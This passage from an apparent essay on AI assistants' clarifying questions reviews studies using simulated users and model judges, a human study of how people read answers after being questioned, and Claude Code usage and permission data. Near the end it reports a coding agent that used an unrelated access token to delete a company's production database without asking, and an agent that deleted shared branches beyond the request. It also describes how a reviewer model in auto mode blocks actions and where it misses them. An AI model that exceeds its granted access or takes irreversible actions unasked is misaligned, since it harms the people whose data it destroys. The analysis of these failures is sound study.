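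Sikes and Sreedharan found that answers can even make a model worse at identifying a person's goals. In a second experiment, they told the models to ask questions, had another model, DeepSeek, answer for the person, and then asked the models again for the person's goals. The table shows how often two models listed all the goals and no others.

| Type of puzzle | Gemma, before | Gemma, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
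|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Serving snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivering packages | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

One reason is that the models more often added goals the person didn't have after asking questions. Qwen's rate rose from 11% of answers to 36%, and Gemma's rose from 17% to 33%.

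The simulated user, DeepSeek, was partly responsible for the poor results. More than 80% of Qwen's questions compared the person's goals with her plan. For example, Qwen asked whether she wanted a photograph of a certain object, given that the plan included calibrating a camera for it. This is a sensible way to find a hidden goal, and it resembles the method described earlier in which a robot works out its questions from its own plan. But Sikes and Sreedharan gave DeepSeek only the goals and the questions, not the plan. DeepSeek sometimes explained steps in the plan anyway, and it sometimes made false statements, such as that the robot's list of goals was complete. At other times it listed every goal, which left Qwen with nothing to work out.

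The strongest models may have less trouble using the answers they receive, at least on well-defined problems. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 540 of the apartment study's tasks that called for a question or a change to the limits, and replied whenever its first response was valid. Astra completed 99.1% of the tasks correctly, compared with 99.8% when it was given the information without having to ask. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed most of the same tasks because it wrapped 501 of its 540 first responses in formatting marks that the scoring program couldn't read, and so got no reply to them. Its low completion rate therefore doesn't show that it can't ask questions.

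### Whose sense of relevance the tests measure

For the STaR-GATE experiments, GPT-4 invented people including Zara, an astrophysicist from the Croatian coast who works in the Andes. She sails to relax and is exchanging mysterious letters with a stranger. GPT-4's ideal advice for her job interview is to expect surprising questions, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving", and to find a routine that calms her as sailing does.

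A careers adviser would probably leave out both. But the training rewards whatever makes this ideal answer more probable, so it could reward a question about Zara's hobbies more than one about the job. GPT-4 wrote the biographies and the ideal answers and also judged the results. A model could therefore improve its score by learning what GPT-4 treats as relevant, whether or not a person in Zara's position would agree.

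As a control, Andukuri and colleagues had the model question the wrong person, then measured how probable the conversation made the ideal answer for the right one. That answer was much less probable than after a conversation with the right person, but its probability still rose with each round of training. They attribute the rise to overlap among the characters GPT-4 invented. A question to a bistro owner who likes music, for example, may also bring out something that applies to a detective who likes jazz and cooking. Some of what the model learned to ask about was therefore common to GPT-4's characters in general.

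Even in the picture study, where people wrote the captions, a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, helped determine which details were important. It weighted each detail by how much it was likely to affect the result, and details with higher weights were more likely to be left out of the request. An assistant whose judgments of importance matched this model's would have an advantage. The model also played the user and judged the descriptions.

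The judges also make mistakes. Tsaknakis and colleagues had three Claude models check whether their judge, GPT-4o, had followed its instructions, and took the majority verdict. By this measure, GPT-4o followed them in 74% of conversations, compared with 41% for GPT-4o-mini and 11% for Mistral 7B. A judge that departs from its instructions in about a quarter of conversations could easily make it hard to tell which of two models is better.

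Simulated users differ from real ones in ways that matter for the regress argument. The user in the Mumbai example had one hidden preference, about spicy food. When Qwen asked which regions of India interested the user, the reply was Maharashtra's food, a preference that GPT-4o had made up. A real traveller who couldn't eat spicy food might well have said so when Qwen asked which local dishes she wanted to try. The simulated user didn't mention it until a question covered it directly, so it was harder to learn from than she would have been.

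The simulated user was also easier to learn from because it had a complete list of its preferences. The woman had overlooked the papers, and she might have answered "Is there anything you'd hate to lose?" by talking about the desk. A simulated user with "papers with my father's handwriting" on its list would have given the right answer at once. These tests therefore show whether a model can draw out concerns that a user is able to state. The customers in the Madrid experiment were similar, since they could answer any question about the systems they had studied.

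The picture study made its test somewhat more realistic by adding 76 real people. Each of them tried to recreate six photographs by describing them and then answering up to 15 questions. The trained assistant's questions improved the descriptions about twice as much as the untrained one's did, although people answered fewer of them. The advantage was smaller than in the simulations, perhaps partly because people started with much fuller descriptions, typically around 74 words long. They still left out visible details, and the better questions recovered some of them. But the photograph determined what counted as correct and participants could look at it whenever they liked, whereas a woman deciding what she wants from her father's study has nothing similar to check.

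More fundamentally, a test can score only the concerns on its list. If the model that writes the list and the model that asks the questions both treat old papers as waste, the hidden wishes won't include the papers, no question will mention them, and the assistant could still score 100%. The master lists used with business students had the same limitation, but the students could write in objectives that the researchers had left out, which a simulated user can't do.

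Researchers could reduce this problem by taking the hidden concerns from people who have been through the situation. For example, they could ask a few hundred people who have cleared a parent's house what they wish they had kept, then check how often a model's questions would have covered it. No language model would have filtered these answers.

### Language models as a source of concerns

According to the regress argument, an assistant needs some sense of what matters before it can ask a good question. A critic can reply that a language model already has one, because it has learned much of what millions of people have written about what they love, regret and argue over. It can therefore write its own master list for almost any decision. Neither the designer nor the woman has to think of handwriting, since she only has to recognise what on the list applies to her.

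The Mumbai example supports this reply. All four models eventually asked about dietary restrictions, although nothing in the request suggested them. They must have learned in training that diners often have them. They couldn't have known that this user avoided spicy food, but that general expectation was enough to prompt the question. The expectation didn't have to match the user's restriction exactly. When Qwen offered "vegetarian, vegan, or gluten-free" as examples, the user answered that it avoided spice.

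In the picture study, the trained assistants guessed the missing details about as badly as the untrained one when they couldn't ask questions. When they could ask, they recovered nearly three times as many. So training on only 290 requests had apparently taught them what sort of detail people put in captions and how to ask for it, but not what was in the new photographs. Some of the improvement may also have come from using the answers better, as in the STaR-GATE experiments. An assistant for clearing houses might similarly learn what sort of thing families keep, and then ask each family about its own belongings.

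When a simulated user had three hidden preferences, the four models in Tsaknakis and colleagues' study satisfied all three in 87% to 93% of medical conversations but only 17% to 50% of shopping ones. This may be because people's concerns about medical care are more predictable than their tastes in shopping. The researchers didn't test this, and the medical preferences may simply have been easier to satisfy with a cautious answer.

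A model might have the right knowledge and not use it when it's needed. If someone asked a current model what people regret throwing away after a parent dies, it would very likely mention letters and handwritten notes, but it might not bring them up while arranging for a van to collect eleven boxes. The tests give some reason to worry about this. In the picture study, the untrained assistant gained little even when it had to ask, and in the *PersonaCUABench* tests described earlier, most of the agents' questions weren't about anything the user had left out. Designers could make the model write the list before it plans anything. GPT-6 Astra improved when it had to set out evidence, which suggests that a step like this can help, although in that test the task already included the possibilities.

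A list can also be too long to be useful. The business students had only about 30 items to read, but a model can easily produce 300, and the woman would stop reading long before the end. So the model has to rank the items, which again requires a sense of what matters, this time to her. Her earlier answers can help. Once she has said that her father wrote at the desk every night, the model should move anything with his writing on it up the list.

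The list will also reflect whose concerns people write about. It will cover a common concern, such as old letters, repeatedly, but it may omit a custom that only a few families follow or that people rarely discuss in public. An uncommon concern can still appear if somebody has written about it. But the families who most need a question are the ones whose concerns a model is least likely to list, and they may be less able than other customers to predict what it will leave out.

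The best test of these lists would be to repeat the master-list experiments with a list that mixes a model's items with items collected from former students. If the model's items reminded students of as many important objectives they had missed as the former students' items did, a language model could do what Keeney did by interviewing the Seagate executives. The researchers should also count how many of the students' own objectives the model missed, since it would never have asked about those.

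Even if the lists turned out to be excellent, asking would not have replaced shared judgments of relevance, because the model would have started with many of them, learned from what people wrote. The Twenty Questions results show how badly the same models can do when they lack a small part of those judgments. The weak form of the regress argument, that an assistant must begin with some sense of what matters, therefore survives. But it is much less of an obstacle in practice, because a designer can start with a model that already has such a sense.

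A general belief that families often want such papers would be enough for the father's notes, but the assistant has to remember it before the van arrives. A model can learn this belief from text. The tests so far give less reason to expect that it would remember in time, because testers usually tell the model that something is missing, or make it ask, before measuring how well it asks.

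## How people and deployed assistants behave once questions are asked

The woman clearing her father's study could still have saved the notes after the assistant finished asking questions. If it had shown her a plan before sending for the van, she might have spotted the line about eleven boxes of papers. Whether she spotted it would depend on how carefully people read a plan after answering questions about it, which researchers have now tested. Records of AI systems in everyday use also show how often assistants ask questions and what people do when they are asked too often.

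### Reading an answer after being questioned

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, recruited 180 people online and gave each three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as renting an apartment or getting a smart lock installed. Each person read a brief with three firm requirements, sent it to an AI assistant, and got a recommendation of about 200 words. For half the people, the assistant first asked two questions about preferences the brief left open.

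Each recommendation had three paragraphs, and each paragraph dealt with one requirement and one open preference. In the smart lock task, for example, one requirement was installation within a week, and the open preference was whether to install the lock oneself or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about two of the three preferences and followed the answers. For the third, it picked an option at random.

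Each person saw three recommendations, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock herself might read about a lock she could fit but that would arrive in two weeks, after her deadline. People could accept a recommendation unchanged, or mark the paragraphs they wanted changed and write what they would ask the assistant.

| | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant? |
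|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | Yes |
| Time spent on the decision page | 81.0 s | 60.4 s | Yes |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faulty answers where the person named the fault | 38% | 30% | No |
| Faulty answers where the person later reported noticing the fault | 50% | 40% | No |
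| Answers for which the person opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |

People who had answered questions also felt that the assistant understood their requirements better, were more satisfied with it, and saw less need to double-check its answers. The two groups didn't differ significantly in their trust in the assistant, their ratings of how useful the answers were, or the mental effort they reported. The review time leaves out time spent answering questions, so the people who answered them may have read faster partly because they had already thought about two of the three parts.

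Some of the rise from 39% to 52% may have a cause other than people missing faults. A person who hadn't answered any questions might send back a faulty recommendation because she wanted a different kind of lock, without noticing the delivery date. Requests based on preference fell from 19% of recommendations to 11%, as the questions were meant to achieve. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the faulty paragraphs, people kept 66% of them after questions and 57% without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. So the experiment shows that people accept more faulty answers after questions, but it is weaker evidence that they overlook more faults.

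### Faults in the matters the questions covered

It is natural to expect people to focus on what a question mentions and neglect everything else. The business students who saw four sample objectives missed more of the others, and people who saw a shortened diagram of car faults hardly noticed what had been left out.

In this experiment, people were more careless about the parts the assistant had asked about. When the fault was in one of those parts, they accepted 60% of faulty recommendations unchanged and named the fault in 23% of cases. When it was in the part the assistant hadn't asked about, they accepted 43% unchanged and named the fault in 37% of cases. That 43% is close to the 39% among people who got no questions, so there is little sign that the questions made anyone neglect the remaining part.

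One explanation is that answering a question makes the whole subject feel settled. The woman who said she would fit the lock herself sees that the recommendation reflects her choice and moves on, although she had settled only who would do the work. The deadline was a separate requirement within the same subject.

The other explanation is that the paragraph suited her. The assistant followed her choice when it had asked, and otherwise picked at random. Both kinds of faulty recommendation contained one randomly chosen option, so a poor fit shouldn't by itself make people reject one kind more often. But someone who dislikes a paragraph may reread it and find the fault. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations. Most real clarifying questions would have both effects, since an assistant asks them to tailor its answer.

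Some people may have seen a fault and let it pass. At the end of the study, the researchers explained each fault and asked whether the person had noticed it. People reported noticing 37% of the faults in matters they had answered questions about and 43% of the other faults, which isn't a significant difference. Across all the faults, people had kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the problem. They may have thought the problem was minor or wrongly remembered noticing it.

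These results are consistent with the earlier experiments, because thinking of a concern is a different task from checking a plan against a list of requirements. A question about furniture could both stop the woman from thinking of the papers and make her careless about the furniture plan. For example, if the assistant asks whether the desk should go to her flat or into storage and she chooses the flat, she might then approve a plan that delivers the desk there three days after the new owners move in.

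The experiment is only weak evidence about the case of the papers. Every fault broke a requirement that the person could see on the screen, whereas the woman had never stated her concern about the notes. People's shorter reading times are a bad sign, since she would have had less time to pause over the line about the boxes. But the word "papers" might have been enough to remind her of the notes. The participants also weren't going to live with these locks or apartments, and might have read more carefully if they had been.

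Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant should do extra checks on the parts it has asked about. This advice is unusually easy to follow because the assistant has a record of its own questions. It could check the desk's delivery date against the sale date without having to work out anything new about what matters to the woman.

### How often assistants ask

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied three collections of English conversations. In WildChat, people let researchers record their conversations with OpenAI models in return for free access. The Bing Chat conversations came from a large commercial service that also ran on OpenAI models. In MultiWOZ, a person played the assistant. The language model GPT-4o-mini labelled the purpose of each turn, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of three of the researchers on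 a small sample.

The AI assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while the people using them asked for it in 6% of theirs. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, so the AI assistants' low rate alone doesn't show that they ask too little. That rate may be enough if the questions are good and the other requests are clear.

Customers of the human assistants asked 1.7 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants did, whereas people talking to the models asked about 16 times as many as the models did. The models gave more than the person had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. People also reworded or corrected their requests in about a fifth of their turns with the models, but in less than a tenth with a human assistant. These figures are consistent with the models guessing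 what people meant and leaving them to fix the result.

The comparison is rough, as Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge, because people brought different tasks to each service. The models are also old by now.

Newer evidence comes mainly from coding agents, which can edit files and run commands on a person's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People who had used it for about ten sessions interrupted 5% of its turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

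Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for these stops:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The agent most often stopped to offer approaches it had already worked out. That can be useful, but it has the same weakness as asking the woman whether to shred the papers or recycle them. When people interrupted the agent, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or correct it (32%). A good question might have brought out some of this earlier, but some of it may have become apparent only after the work started. Anthropic admits that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

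Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, across about 400,000 sessions, people made on average about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. This division of labour would have destroyed the notes, because the woman decided that the room should be empty and left the assistant to decide where the boxes would go.

People who knew more about their task also got better results. Sessions with apparent novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate or more expert users, even when the researchers compared similar kinds of work. If the agent's questions could make up for whatever a person fails to mention, we would expect a smaller gap. But novices may be unable to answer a good question, and Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the two ratings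 aren't independent.

### When people are asked too often

A permission prompt, such as "May I run this command?", is a very simple clarifying question. For a long time, Claude Code asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. This resembles the rule that an assistant should check with the person before doing anything irreversible, except that most of the prompts concern harmless actions.

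People approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. Most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't paying attention.

To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. At some point, one of the prompts showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of these commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%.

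The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Anthropic also published the results to justify a product change, so they warrant some caution. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, wants more independent verification of the company's claims about resisting malicious instructions but agrees that people tire of confirming things.

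When answers are this careless, a question may not be worth asking. In the earlier calculation for the study, a question had to be worth more than 1, the penalty for asking. If the woman would stop a harmful action only 13.6% of the time, the question would never be worth more than about 0.49, so the assistant would do better to decide by itself whether to recycle or store the papers.

If an assistant must ask before every irreversible step, the user has to judge whether each step matters, and after dozens of prompts many users seem to stop judging.

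People pay more attention to some questions than to others. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may need more correction than single commands do, so attention may not explain all of the difference in rejection rates. Still, the woman would probably have been more likely to save the notes if she had seen the eleven boxes in a one-page plan than if the assistant had asked about each box after fifty other questions.

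Anthropic's solution was to ask people less. In "auto mode", a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. The second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for permission. Auto mode still requires a judgment about which actions matter, but a model usually makes it instead of the user.

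The second model has more trouble when the danger depends on what the person meant. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the model missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission. In one example, adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a piece of software. The agent began deleting branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The woman's request to clear the study was just as broad, and a reviewer could easily have taken it as permission to recycle the papers.

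### An agent that deleted a company's database

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Jer Crane, the company's founder. He was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

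The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found that some login credentials didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It needed an access token to do that, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

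The volume held the live customer data. Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too, and the latest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had records of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab reports on Railway's blog that Railway later recovered the database.

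When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, hadn't checked, and "should have asked you first". A language model's explanation of its earlier behaviour may be only a plausible story, so this is weak evidence of why it acted. The sequence of events is better supported, since Railway also describes an agent finding a token and using it to delete the volume. Crane's account still comes from an angry customer who blamed both Cursor and Railway.

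The first of the four judgments that asking requires is noticing that there is something to ask. The agent should have asked a question and didn't. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it had been instructed never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user requested them. (Git is a program that tracks changes to code.) Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the agent may not have connected the rule with what it was doing. It may also have considered asking and decided against it. It isn't clear from Crane's account which happened.

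The agent never asked a question, but if it had, the wording would have mattered. If it had asked, "May I delete the staging volume to fix a login problem?", Crane might have assumed that only test data was at risk and said yes. But deleting storage is a strange way to fix a login problem, so Crane might well have asked why, which gave the question a fair chance of working.

The agent asked no questions, so it had no answers whose implications it could miss, and the record gives no evidence of when it would have stopped asking. It did miss the implications of its own action, as Dennett's first robot did when it pulled out the wagon with the bomb still on it.

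Railway responded by making deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website. This protects customers even when neither they nor their agents foresee the problem, so it reduces how much anyone has to judge in advance. The assistant in the study could similarly have kept the boxes in a garage for a month before recycling them. But a delay helps only if somebody notices the loss in time. The rental firms noticed by the next morning, whereas the woman might not have thought of the notes until the following winter.

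### What usage records leave out

A log of the assistant's work would show three sensible questions, three prompt answers and no interruptions. It would also show that the assistant cleared the study on time and under budget, and perhaps that the woman thanked it. The job would be a success by most of the measures used in this kind of research.

The log would have no entry for the question about the papers, because nobody thought of it. Researchers can count the questions an assistant asked and have somebody judge whether they were useful, but they can't count the missing ones in the same way. If an assistant rarely asks questions, people's requests may have been clear, the assistant may have guessed well, or it may have missed many questions it should have asked. People reveal some of what it missed when they interrupt, but only if they notice while the assistant is still working.

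Measures of success can also miss needs that nobody mentioned. Anthropic counts a coding session as a verified success if Claude judges that it achieved the person's aim and there is hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. The company says it can't observe what happens afterwards. A program could pass every test and still lack something its users need.

Accident reports provide some evidence, but they favour losses that are large, sudden and easy to trace. PocketOS noticed its loss quickly because its customers couldn't do business. If the woman notices a year later that her father's notes are gone, she is unlikely to report it to the company that made the assistant, and may not remember that the assistant handled the boxes. These reports therefore can't show how often assistants fail to ask about something that matters.

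Researchers could learn more by asking people several months later what they wish the assistant had checked with them. The woman would probably mention the notes, but she wouldn't mention the share certificate in the atlas because she would never have found out it was there.
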